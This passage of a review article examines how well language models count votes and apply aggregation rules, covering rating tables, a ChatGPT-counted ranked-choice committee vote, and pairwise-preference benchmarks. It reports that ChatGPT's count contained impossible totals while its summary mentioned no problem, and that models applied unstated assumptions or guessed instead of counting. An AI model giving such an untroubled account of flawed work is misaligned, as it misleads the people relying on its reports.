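Research on simpler tasks supports the same conclusion. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find a row by its value in one column and report its value in another. Every table had 256 cells, but the shapes varied. With 64 rows and 4 columns, the models were 42 to 54 points more accurate when the table was written out row by row than when it was written column by column. With 4 rows and 64 columns, they were 35 to 59 points more accurate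 when it was written column by column.

If each person has a row, a table of four people rating 50 items is close to that second shape, and writing it column by column groups the ratings by item. Ma and colleagues also traced wrong answers to the cells they came from and found that, when the table was written row by row, the models tended to pick the correct row but the wrong column. In a preference profile, that error would assign an item a rating that the same person gave to a different item.

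*MMTU* (2025), a benchmark for working with tables, includes a test that only requires a model to retrieve one fact from a known position. Accuracy was 0.81 with 50 rows and 5 columns, but 0.43 with 5 rows and 50 columns. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) reports that language models answer questions much less accurately on long tables than on short ones, and that tables with more than 20 columns were difficult for every kind of system it compared.

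But distance between the ratings cannot be the only factor. The plain table also listed the ratings user by user, yet at 400 ratings it did as well as grouping by item. Waterschoot and colleagues tested the three layouts only with Phi4, and the layouts might rank differently with another model. Still, a single accuracy figure for "applying ADD" means little without the layout, and someone pasting in a group's ratings could halve the accuracy by choosing the wrong one.

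### Examples, explanations and film titles

Waterschoot and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt, again with Phi4 and the 50-item tables. With the original prompt, overall accuracy on these tables was 0.57.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Three worked examples | 0.85 |
| Request for an explanation | 0.59 |
| Film titles instead of item numbers | 0.53 |

There were 245 of these tables, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 3 points. The small changes from explanations and film titles could easily be noise.

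The film titles came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They could have hurt Phi4's performance if it had favoured films from its training data over the ones the group liked. A drop of 4 points is weak evidence of that, although the test covered only films.

In STEER, asking for reasoning raised every model's performance. The explanation that Waterschoot and colleagues requested may have had a different effect because of its position. It was the third field, after the fields for the rule and the recommendation. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so if Phi4 filled in the fields in that order, it had already named a winner when it started to explain. The explanation could then describe or justify the answer but not help to calculate it.

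The worked examples helped far more. Each prompt included three extra 50-item tables, for groups of 2, 4 and 8, with the correct answer under the rule being applied but no intermediate steps. Accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93 for tables of 100 ratings, from 0.53 to 0.92 for 200, and from 0.40 to 0.71 for 400.

The examples added 700 ratings to every prompt, so even the smallest prompt contained 800. Phi4 still did much better than it had with 100 ratings and no examples, so the amount of text can't be the main reason for its original failures. The examples may have clarified what the rule required or what a correct answer should look like.

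*TableRouter* (2026) reports that adding calculated statistics to the prompt raised accuracy on questions about long tables by up to 40 points, even when the model already had every row it needed. A comparable aid in the rating task would be to give the model each item's total or lowest rating, but the model would then have very little of the rule left to apply.

The size of the gain from worked examples is somewhat uncertain because of how the answers were marked. Under MPL, the correct answers in the examples would typically have been lists of about 9, 16 and 27 items. Phi4 might have learned from them to give longer lists, which would raise its score even if it were no better at finding winners. The article reports the length of the models' lists only for the original prompt.

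Long lists under MPL can't account for all the improvement. That rule covers about a quarter of the tables, and a random item is right on about 34 percent of those. Raising that to 100 percent would add about 16 points to overall accuracy, but the actual gain was 28 points. Longer lists could also help somewhat under APP, where two-person groups often produce ties, but they would help little under ADD or LMS. So at least part of the gain is probably real. Reporting list lengths with and without examples would show how much.

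### Wrong answers and the other rules

Waterschoot and colleagues count how often the models were wrong, but they don't compare the wrong answers with the winners under the other three rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models lean towards a compromise option.

Suppose two people give one restaurant a 10 and a 4, and both give another a 6. The first restaurant wins under ADD by 14 to 12, and the second wins under LMS. If a model kept naming the second when told to use ADD, it would be favouring the option that nobody dislikes. If it named the first when told to use LMS, it might be adding up the ratings regardless of the instruction. The experiment would count both simply as wrong answers.

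Comparing wrong answers with the winners under the other rules would be easy, because the program that calculated the correct winner could calculate those too. However, more than half of all items on the largest tables win under MPL, so a wrong answer to an ADD question would usually match an MPL winner by chance. LMS has fewer winners, but wrong answers would still match them more often than random guesses would. An item with a high total often has no very low rating, so a model that narrowly miscounts under ADD may well pick the LMS winner.

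The accuracy figures are weak evidence against a strong lean towards compromise. Of the four rules, LMS most directly favours an option that nobody dislikes, so a model with such a lean should have found it relatively easy. The four models did worst on LMS, although its two-step calculation may have hidden any such lean.

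## A ranked-choice election counted by ChatGPT

A committee at Tennessee Tech University had ChatGPT count a real ranked-choice vote and posted the reply online with a hand count underneath. The vote was about general education, the courses that all students must take whatever their degree. The committee had to fit a new digital literacy category into a fixed total of 41 credit hours. The university's *Review of Gen Ed Categories and Credit Hour Requirements*, an early working document, sets out four ways to do this, and there were ten by the time of the vote.

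The count is undated, but ChatGPT probably did it before 27 March 2025, when Tennessee Tech's curriculum committee approved the new curriculum (slides from *University Faculty Meeting*, 2025). The document doesn't give the prompt or the version of ChatGPT, but any version from that period is now well out of date.

### The totals in each round

The document's text gives ChatGPT's totals for each round but not the individual rankings, so ChatGPT's arithmetic is easier to check than its reading of the ballots.

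| Proposal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| 5 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 7 | 0 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **21** | **21** | **23** | **21** |

ChatGPT removed Proposals 5, 7 and 9 after round 1, Proposals 2 and 6 after round 2, and Proposal 4 after round 3. In round 4 it removed Proposal 10 and declared Proposal 3 the winner with 12 votes, one more than the 11 needed for a majority of 21.

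The vote counts in rounds 1 and 2 add up, and the votes for Proposals 5 and 9 move to Proposals 1 and 8. Tennessee Tech's *Gen Ed Committee Voting Results*, which collects committee members' reasons for their choices, gives slight outside support for round 1. It has entries for seven proposals but none for 5, 7 or 9, the three that ChatGPT put last.

Round 3 has 23 votes from 21 voters. Removing Proposals 2 and 6 freed four votes, but Proposal 3 gained five and Proposal 1 gained one. The total returns to 21 in round 4, but Proposal 10 drops from three votes to none while still in the race. That can't happen under IRV, because an option keeps all its ballots until it is eliminated.

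Both errors could come from moving votes too early. Suppose that three of the four votes from Proposals 2 and 6 went to Proposal 3 and one went to Proposal 1. Proposal 3 would then have seven votes, and the round would add up to 21. Adding Proposal 4's two votes gives nine, the figure ChatGPT reported, so it may have counted those two votes for both proposals. Proposal 10's three votes then bring Proposal 3 to 12, which matches round 4 if ChatGPT moved them before announcing the removal. This is only a reconstruction, because the account doesn't record where these votes went. If it is right, the final totals of 12, 5 and 4 were correct despite the earlier errors.

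ChatGPT counted 23 votes on 21 ballots. A properly working program would not have made that error, so ChatGPT probably wrote out the count as text instead of running code. The summary at the end of its reply does not mention any problem.

### What ties can explain

The person who checked the count by hand also found that Proposal 3 won, beating Proposal 8 by 13 votes to 8. But in the hand count, Proposal 6 was still in the race in the second-to-last round, with six votes to Proposal 3's eight and Proposal 8's seven. ChatGPT had removed it much earlier, after round 2. The checker suspected that the difference came from how each count handled ties.

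This is plausible for Proposal 6. In round 2 it tied for last place with Proposals 2 and 4 at two votes each, so the tie-break determined whether it was eliminated. The 21 invented ballots below show how one set of rankings could lead to both results. They list only the choices that affect the two counts.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 6, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 3 |
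| 2 | 10, 3 |
| 1 | 10, 6, 3 |
| 1 | 2, 3 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 6, 8 |
| 1 | 5, 1, 8 |
| 1 | 9, 8 |

These ballots reproduce ChatGPT's totals for rounds 1 and 2. If the counter draws lots and eliminates Proposal 4 first, both of its ballots move to Proposal 6, giving it four votes. The counter then eliminates Proposals 2, 10 and 1, leaving Proposals 3, 8 and 6 with eight, seven and six votes, as in the hand count. Proposal 3 then wins by 13 to 8.

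If the draws instead remove Proposals 6 and 2, Proposal 4 remains with two votes and Proposal 3 has seven. Removing Proposal 4 and then Proposal 10 brings Proposal 3 to 12 votes, with five for Proposal 8 and four for Proposal 1. These match ChatGPT's final totals, although the two counts differ on which proposals were still in contention.

Not every tie-breaking rule would remove Proposals 2 and 6 before Proposal 4. Assuming ChatGPT was right to give Proposal 4 no new votes, always removing the tied proposal with the lowest number would have eliminated it straight after Proposal 2, and always removing the one with the highest number would have eliminated it straight after Proposal 6. The version of IRV in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would have removed all three tied proposals together. Two draws by lot could have produced ChatGPT's choice, but ChatGPT mentions no draw. The only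 reason it gives is that Proposals 2 and 6 had the fewest votes, which was equally true of Proposal 4.

The checker planned to test whether tie-breaking rules would reproduce ChatGPT's results. No such rule could, because a tie-break only decides which option is eliminated. It cannot create two extra votes or take three away from an option still in the race.

Proposal 3 also won under both orders of removal in the invented example, but that doesn't guarantee the same result for the real ballots. Neither count has a stated tie-breaking rule, and in the five-voter profile from Procaccia and Singh, the choice of tie-breaking rule alone decided the winner. Proposal 3 is the likely winner because the two counts agree, but their agreement doesn't show that it would have won under every reasonable tie-breaking rule.

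### Removing several options at once

ChatGPT twice removed more than one proposal in a single step. Election officials call this batch elimination, and it can be legitimate. *Explaining Batch Elimination in Ranked Choice Voting Elections*, a guide from FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, traces the practice to attempts to simplify hand counts.

A counter can safely eliminate a group of the lowest options together if their combined votes are fewer than the votes of the next option up. San Francisco's charter sets this condition, and the Berkeley Municipal Code's *Elimination of More Than One Candidate* (2008) sets an equivalent one. Even if one option in the group received all the others' votes, it would still trail the next option, so eliminating options one at a time would also remove the whole group before any other option. Each of the group's ballots would then count for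 the same remaining option, regardless of the order of elimination.

The group's combined votes must be strictly fewer than the next option's, because if they were equal, an option in the group might still tie with it.

| After round | Proposals removed | Their combined votes | Fewest votes among the rest | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 4 | 2 | No |
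| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

After round 1, ChatGPT could safely have removed Proposal 7, which had no votes, but not Proposals 5, 7 and 9 together. If the voter who ranked Proposal 5 first ranked Proposal 9 second, removing Proposal 5 would have given Proposal 9 two votes, level with Proposals 1, 2, 4 and 6, and Proposal 9 might have survived a tie-break. ChatGPT's account shows only where the two votes ended up after all three proposals were removed, which isn't enough to rule this out.

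The removal after round 2 was much further from meeting the condition. Including Proposal 4 in the removal still wouldn't have met it, because the three tied proposals had six votes between them and the next-lowest proposals had three each. The rule required the counter to break the tie, remove one proposal and look at its ballots before removing another.

Batch elimination is sometimes described as removing candidates who can't win. Penrose's *What is batch elimination* uses this description to explain why Maine removed two candidates together in a congressional race. The description is accurate only if "can't win" means that the vote totals already rule out a victory. In Saari's profile of 15 drinkers, milk loses to both beer and wine head-to-head, so it can't win under IRV. But removing milk at the start would send its six ballots to wine, which would beat beer by 10 to 5, whereas the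 full IRV count elects beer. Milk has the most first-place votes, so it never meets the condition for batch elimination.

Batch elimination can also make a tie-break unnecessary. Under one version of the *Code of Maine Rules*, officials broke ties for last place by lot, but could skip the draw if the tied candidates had no mathematical chance of winning. Under the current *Maine Revised Statutes*, officials remove one last-place candidate at a time and break ties by lot. They must record the result of the draw and use it again in any recount. If ChatGPT or the checker had kept a similar record, readers could tell whether a tie caused their difference over Proposal 6.

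### Why instant-runoff counts go wrong

Plurality and Borda counts need only one pass through the ballots, since the counter can add each ballot's votes or points to a running total and then set the ballot aside. IRV requires the counter to keep the ballots and return to them after each candidate is removed, because two ballots in the same pile can have different next choices. RCTab's *Tabulation Options for RCV Tabulation*, the manual for a vote-counting program, explains that the process needs the full set of ballots.

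A language model counting a ranked-choice election in prose has to keep track of which options remain and which option each ballot currently counts for, while also avoiding ordinary counting errors. ChatGPT's account traces only one transferred ballot to a particular voter, whom it calls "P3", a label that could easily be mistaken for Proposal 3. For the other transfers, it gives new totals without identifying the ballots that moved.

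People have found the bookkeeping difficult too. In 2003, San Francisco wanted to count its mayoral race by hand and tabulate the results with purchased software. The San Francisco Department of Elections, in *Implementation of Ranked-Choice Voting*, reports that a state panel refused to certify the method, partly because it was difficult to track voters' choices as candidates were eliminated. The city also had to write a procedure for ties among the candidates with the fewest votes, because its charter gave none. The software built for the 2004 election needed correcting after tests showed that it stopped at 18 elimination rounds.

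An early mistake can also do more damage under IRV than under rules that count everything once. In the last three-way round of the Tennessee Tech hand count, Proposal 8 had seven votes and Proposal 6 had six. If one of Proposal 8's ballots had belonged to Proposal 6, a correct count would have eliminated Proposal 8 instead. Proposal 6 would then have needed only four of Proposal 8's six remaining ballots to beat Proposal 3 by 11 to 10. A one-ballot error under IRV can change who reaches the final even when the eventual winner is well ahead of the other finalist, while under Borda it can change the winner only if the leaders are already close.

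Someone without access to the ballots can catch some of these mistakes. In every round, the votes for the remaining proposals plus any ballots with no remaining choice should equal the number of voters, and no remaining proposal should have fewer votes than in the round before. ChatGPT's round 3 fails the first check, and its round 4 fails the second. But a count that transferred every vote from an eliminated proposal to the wrong remaining proposal would pass both, so passing is much weaker evidence that a count is correct than failing is that it contains a mistake.

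### No controlled test of IRV counting

The Tennessee Tech count is a single case, so it can't show how often ChatGPT would name the right winner. Proposal 3 was tied for the lead in round 1, so a guess between the two leaders would have had a 50% chance of picking it. The errors are better evidence, because they show that a model could name the probable winner while describing a count that could not have happened.

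A search found no controlled test in which researchers gave models from 2025 or 2026 a set of ballots, told them to apply IRV and scored the winners they named. The closest is the strategic-voting benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, which has no model results yet. Its 120 IRV elections have five voters and three to five options, so finding a winner takes at most four eliminations. The prompts state a tie-breaking order, which avoids the ambiguity in the Tennessee Tech case.

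Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues expect models to make fewer successful and more failed attempts to manipulate IRV than plurality. They cite experiments by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information and found IRV comparatively hard to manipulate and Borda comparatively easy. Those networks were not language models, and voting strategically takes more than counting, so neither the prediction nor the result shows how accurately a chatbot would count an IRV election.

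The planned test also limits each reply to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and its sample prompts for sincere voting ask only for a ballot. A test of IRV counting would need room for the totals in every round, because a test that marked only the winner would probably have given ChatGPT's count for Tennessee Tech full credit.

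## Counting pairwise preferences in long and incomplete rankings

Condorcet methods such as Copeland's avoid IRV's rounds of elimination, but they require counting, for many pairs of options, how many voters prefer one to the other. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four language models for such counts, using rankings by 50 or 100 people. Most of their study concerns how to assign houses or partners, but these counts are the basic step of every Condorcet method.

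### How many counts an election needs

A set of m options has m(m−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four options, 45 for ten and 1,225 for 50. If all voters rank every option without ties, it is enough to count the voters who prefer A to B, because everyone else prefers B to A.

Copeland's method needs all of these counts, but finding a Condorcet winner takes fewer. The counter can compare the first two options, keep the winner (or either one if they tie), compare it with the third, and so on. After m − 1 counts, one option remains, and every other option has lost or tied at least one comparison. The remaining option is the Condorcet winner only if it also beats the rivals it hasn't yet faced, which takes at most m − 2 more counts to check. For 50 options, the total is at most 97 counts.

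Many miscounts don't change which option wins. If 67 of 100 voters prefer A to B and a model counts 64, A still wins. Small errors matter when the majority is narrow. In the five-option profile from Procaccia and Singh, R is the Condorcet winner but beats Q by only 51 to 49, and Q beats the other three options. A model that credits one of R's 51 voters to Q will find a tie and report that there is no Condorcet winner. If it credits two of them to Q, it will report Q as the Condorcet winner, even if it gets the other nine counts right.

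### Accuracy with 50 and 100 rankings

Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Newer models have since replaced the first three. The prompt gave random rankings in JSON, with one list per person from best to worst. A profile of size 50 has 50 people ranking 50 options, which makes 2,500 entries, and a profile of size 100 has 10,000.

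The design called for 30 queries of each type, without worked examples or tools, and an answer was correct only if the number was exactly right. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Complete, size 50 | Complete, size 100 | With ties, size 50 | With ties, size 100 | Options missing, size 50 | Options missing, size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
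| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| OSS-120B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every figure at size 50 is a multiple of one tenth. That would be unlikely with 30 queries, so those columns may be based on only ten. Even so, the drop from size 50 to size 100 on complete rankings is too large to dismiss, at 33 points for Gemini, 57 for Claude and 60 for GPT-5.2. The small models in the rating experiment declined similarly as their tables grew.

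Ties lowered accuracy by 20 to 40 points at size 50, but by only 3 to 7 points at size 100, which is within sampling error. Each of these rankings had two groups of tied options, marked by inner brackets, and a person who ties A with B counts for neither. Ties also make it necessary to count both the people who prefer A to B and those who prefer B to A, because if 24 of 50 people prefer A, anywhere from 0 to 26 could prefer B.

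When the models were wrong on complete rankings of size 100, they missed by an average of 2.62 votes (Claude), 2.83 (GPT-5.2) and 4.54 (Gemini). A program that always answered "50" would be right about 8 percent of the time on random rankings and miss by an average of 4.3 votes when wrong. Claude was right 13 percent of the time, which is barely better, but its smaller misses suggest that it was doing some counting. OSS-120B missed by an average of 27.7 votes. Hosseini and colleagues treat this result as an anomaly of the model and exclude it from their main conclusions about counting. OSS-120B did sometimes pick the right count from a list of choices.

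A Condorcet method depends only on which option in each pair is ahead, so the share of exactly correct counts understates how useful the counts are. As a rough estimate, suppose each of GPT-5.2's wrong counts at size 100 was off by three votes, too high as often as too low. About 30 percent of those errors would change which option is ahead or create or break a tie. GPT-5.2 would then get about 18 percent of the head-to-head results wrong, even though 60 percent of its counts were wrong.

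That estimate is pessimistic for most real groups, because random rankings produce so many close majorities. Hosseini and colleagues did not test more structured rankings and don't expect them to change the results. They may be right about exact counts, but when a group's members largely agree, far larger counting errors could still yield the correct majorities.

### How small slips accumulate

All four models could read a single ranking when the prompt contained a whole profile. They correctly named which of two options a given person preferred in every test at sizes 50 and 100, and their accuracy at size 200 was between 0.80 and 1.00. They had trouble when they had to repeat this step for every person and keep a tally.

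If a model errs on each ballot with independent probability γ, its chance of processing N ballots without error is (1 − γ)^N. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 0.40 over 100 ballots corresponds to an error rate of 0.9 percent per ballot, Gemini's to 0.6 percent and Claude's to 2 percent. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since two errors in opposite directions cancel. A model with an error rate of 0.9 percent would answer 30 single-ballot questions perfectly about three times out of four, even though it fails on most 100-ballot profiles.

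However, the error rate doesn't seem to be constant. At 0.9 percent, GPT-5.2 would get only about 63 percent of its counts right at size 50, but it got them all right. It probably makes more errors per ballot when the ballots are longer and the prompt has four times as many entries.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the same accumulation of errors in easy but tedious problems. In one test, models had to count how often certain words occurred in a passage. GPT-4o could count one word perfectly. When it had to count six words in the longer passages, it succeeded on only 30 percent of them, even though a passage counted as a success if any of five attempts was right. OpenAI's o1 scored at least 95 percent on the same passages but fell below 40 percent when counting three or more words in much longer ones. These models are now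 old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

In a newer check, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4, how many there were. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, but large counts in long texts remained difficult. They explain this with the same formula, in which the slip rate grows with the length of the text.

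Other work also finds that newer models do worse on longer inputs. On the synthetic part of *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark for combining information from long texts, GPT-5.2's score fell from 62 with 8,000 tokens to 23 with 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91 to 62. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that a model's own earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, though reasoning before answering reduces this effect. In a written tally, one misread ballot could therefore lead to further errors and throw the count off by more than one vote.

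Language models seem to lose track of a count altogether beyond a certain list length, so independent slips don't explain every failure. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted lists of up to 317 items exactly, apart from a few isolated slips, and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Across 294 sets of measurements, accuracy typically dropped from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range equal to about a tenth of the model's limit. If independent slips at a constant rate were the only cause, the list would have to become seven times as long to produce the same drop.

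That limit also depended on the punctuation between items. One leading model counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. Counting preferences is harder than counting a simple list because it requires finding two options on every ballot and comparing their positions, so Claude Fable 5 might count preferences accurately only on far fewer than 317 ballots.

### Guessing instead of counting

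Malek and colleagues also found that models sometimes take a shortcut instead of doing the calculation. On logic questions, the models looked for quick ways to rule out answers, and in a travel-planning task they concluded that no route could work after trying a few. Such guesses are less likely to succeed on larger problems.

Malek and colleagues don't report this behaviour for counting, but Shan and colleagues found something similar inside their models. When a model had to answer immediately, its attention was spread over all the records and its total was unreliable. Even in short texts, median accuracy fell from 100 percent with three records to 30 percent with ten and zero with 20. When the model reasoned first, it went through the records one by one. A group that asks only for a number may therefore get an estimate, such as 52 out of 100 voters, that it can't tell apart from an actual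 count.

Models that answer immediately can make mistakes even on tiny inputs. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether strings of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. It was right on every string of up to four digits but wrong on 11000. Sato recommends reporting the largest size at which a model makes no errors, because an average can hide isolated failures. In his multiplication test, Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6 percent of the products up to 99 × 99 right but made its first error when one factor reached 43.

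The same idea would work for vote counts. Ten voters choosing between two options can produce only 1,024 different sets of ballots, so a tester could try them all.

### When a ranking leaves an option out

Hosseini and colleagues call a question determined if the given preferences imply a single answer, and undetermined otherwise. Suppose Ann ranks A first and B second and leaves out C and D. Her ranking shows that she prefers A to B, but it doesn't show whether she prefers C to D, and her answer could change the count for that pair.

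To create incomplete rankings, the study cut off each person's list at a random point between half its length and the end. At size 50, an average pair of options would appear together on about 29 of the 50 lists, while 17 would include only one of the two and 4 would include neither. The exact count of people who prefer one option to the other depends on what an omission means, which the prompt didn't explain. Under the study's general rule, the correct reply to an undetermined question is that there isn't enough information.

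The models often gave a number anyway, counting each person as preferring any listed option to any unlisted one. At size 50, this way of counting reproduces 89 percent of Gemini's wrong answers, 83 percent of GPT-5.2's and 43 percent of Claude's.

The assumption is plausible, because counts of ranked ballots commonly place unlisted options below listed ones, and Hosseini and colleagues themselves treat unranked options as unacceptable in their matching and allocation tasks. The last column below shows what accuracy would be if answers based on the assumption also counted as correct.

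| Model and size | Complete rankings | Options missing, as scored | Options missing, assumption accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2, 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

If we accept the assumption, the models' accuracy at size 50 is close to their accuracy on complete rankings. Most of their apparent errors at that size came from how they interpreted omissions, and few came from bad arithmetic.

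How unlisted options are counted can decide an election. Suppose three of nine voters rank A above B, four rank B above A, and two list only A. A wins 5 to 4 if listed options beat unlisted ones, but B wins 4 to 3 if only ballots that list both options count. A model that reports only the winner makes this choice for the voters without disclosing it.

Models rarely disclosed such assumptions in a related test, which gave them one person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person preferred. If one bundle contains the person's first and tenth choices and the other contains the second and third, the ranking doesn't determine which bundle the person prefers. All four models nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item. They described this rule as an assumption in at most 17 percent of their responses and applied it without saying so in 70 to 100 percent.

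The winner can be clear even when the exact count isn't. If 30 of 50 people prefer A to B, 10 prefer B to A, and the preferences of the other 10 are unclear, the count for A is between 30 and 40, and A wins either way. For a group making a decision, that range would be a better reply than either "30" or "not enough information".

### What happens when the prompt offers "not enough information"

Hosseini and colleagues also tried adding "if known" to the question, or offering multiple choices that included "not enough information". The clearest evidence of the downside comes from questions about one person's preferences among 100 options, where the prompt gave 150 statements such as "A over B" instead of a ranking. If a chain of these statements leads from A to C, the person must prefer A to C. The answer is undetermined when no chain links the two options in either direction.

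| Model | No chain, open question | No chain, multiple choice | Chain exists, open question | Chain exists, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| OSS-120B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With the extra option, every model recognized all the undetermined questions, but Claude became much worse at the answerable ones. Only Gemini improved without any loss. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B score very well in the first column largely because they tended to stop searching early and conclude that there was no chain. A test with only undetermined questions would have marked that conclusion correct.

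The remedy also worked less well on the bundles, where three of the four models rarely chose "not enough information". A general warning against making assumptions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on undetermined bundle questions from 0 to 0.80, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.43 on determined ones. Worked examples of one kind of missing information didn't help with another kind. On questions about an unranked item, Claude scored 0.97 after seeing examples of that kind and 0.00 after examples about bundles.

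These tests cover one person's preferences, so the effect could be larger or smaller when counting preferences across a whole group. A group can avoid much of the problem by stating in the prompt that listed options beat unlisted ones and that two unlisted options tie. Every count then has a definite answer, and the model doesn't need to choose its own convention or refuse to reply.

### Feedback and code execution

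Hosseini and colleagues tested two further kinds of help, mostly on matching and allocation problems. In one problem, people who each own a house look for a set of trades that no group could improve on by trading among themselves. In the other, members of two groups pair up so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. Some of these problems have no solution, which the model has to recognize.

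When GPT-5.2 or OSS-120B gave a wrong answer, a checking program identified the errors, and the model could try again up to twice. This helped substantially with the house trades but hardly at all with the pairs, where the models tended to answer that no solution existed, leaving the program no proposed pairs to check. The method would make little sense for vote counts, since a program needs the correct count to detect a wrong one.

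The models did much better on moderately sized problems when they could write and run code. With 30 people trading houses, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent when a solution existed and from 0 to 70 percent when none did. The code tests had only ten problems of each kind, so these figures are rough. Even with code, GPT-5.2 scored 0 percent on solvable problems and 10 percent on unsolvable ones when the pairing problem had 50 people on each side.

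The code failed on large problems because of the methods the models chose. For ten people, the models could resort to checking all 3.6 million possible assignments, but larger groups have far too many to check, and the alternatives they used were unreliable. Pairwise vote counting avoids this difficulty because a program can compare every pair among 100 options on 100 ballots almost instantly, with 495,000 simple checks.

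Hosseini and colleagues also had the models write code to answer their preference questions. They report that this eliminated size-related errors when the answer was determined, but they give no separate accuracy for vote counts. The models always got undetermined bundle and ranking questions wrong because they wrote their assumptions into the programs. If B is missing from a ballot, a program that counts how many people prefer A to B might put B last or skip the ballot. In the nine-voter example, this choice determines whether A or B wins.

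## Asking a model for the best compromise

A group that asks a language model for "the best compromise" has not named a voting rule, so no calculation can prove the reply right or wrong. It is still useful to compare the reply with the options people pick when they decide on behalf of a group, and with the model's own answers when the prompt names a rule. A model might favour compromise when the prompt leaves the choice open and still count first places correctly when told to.

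### What people choose for other people

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, had 405 Swiss students make choices for groups of five. In the main part of the experiment, the five were online workers, and each option was a way of dividing five paid tasks among them. The student saw how every worker ranked the options, then picked one for the group. The researchers matched one student in four with a real group without revealing which decision would count, so every student had a reason to take each choice seriously. Abstract symbols stood for the options, so a student who thought that nobody should have to filter hate speech, for instance, couldn't tell which option spared a worker that task.

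With five voters and three options, there are only 42 profiles that differ in more than the names of the voters and options. Ambuehl and Bernheim used the 17 that best distinguish between voting rules. A person's choices in many of these show how much they value a second place. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s and a last place 0. Rules with a larger s favour compromise more. Plurality has s = 0, the Borda count has s = 1/2, and the veto rule (fewest last places wins) has s = 1.

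Four of the profiles show how the students' choices changed as the case for compromise got weaker. In each, a majority ranks one option first, but there is a rival that fewer voters rank last.

| Rankings, best to worst | Majority's favourite | Rival | Rival wins if s is above | Chose the favourite | Chose the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × C, A, B; 2 × A, B, C | C | A | 1/3 | 13% | 86% |
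| 2 × A, C, B; 1 × A, B, C; 2 × C, B, A | A | C | 1/2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 × C, B, A; 2 × A, B, C | C | B | 3/5 | 38% | 61% |
| 4 × C, B, A; 1 × A, B, C | C | B | 4/5 | 70% | 29% |

The top row uses Maura-Rivero and colleagues' profile of five voters and three colours, with the names changed. They object to red winning under Borda, but 86 percent of the students chose the option that corresponds to red.

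In the bottom row, four of the five workers rank C first. C wins under plurality, Borda, IRV and Copeland. B's only advantage is that nobody ranks it last, yet 29 percent of the students chose B.

Ambuehl and Bernheim classified the students by comparing each one's 17 choices with the choices that 22 rules would produce. These were 15 scoring rules (single values or ranges of s), four runoff rules and three rules based on head-to-head comparisons. They assumed that each student follows one rule but, with some probability, picks at random on any given profile. They then assigned each student the most probable combination of rule and error rate. They also included a reversed version of every rule to detect students who wanted to harm their group, and found almost none.

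In this classification, 62.5 percent of the students used a scoring rule with s above 1/2, which means they cared more about sparing someone a last choice than about giving someone a first choice. The two most common rules were the Borda count and a near-veto rule with s between 4/5 and 1. Only 1 percent used plurality, 4.7 percent used a runoff rule, and fewer than 5 percent used the Condorcet rule. The Condorcet share rose to 10.6 percent when Ambuehl and Bernheim counted every possible rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

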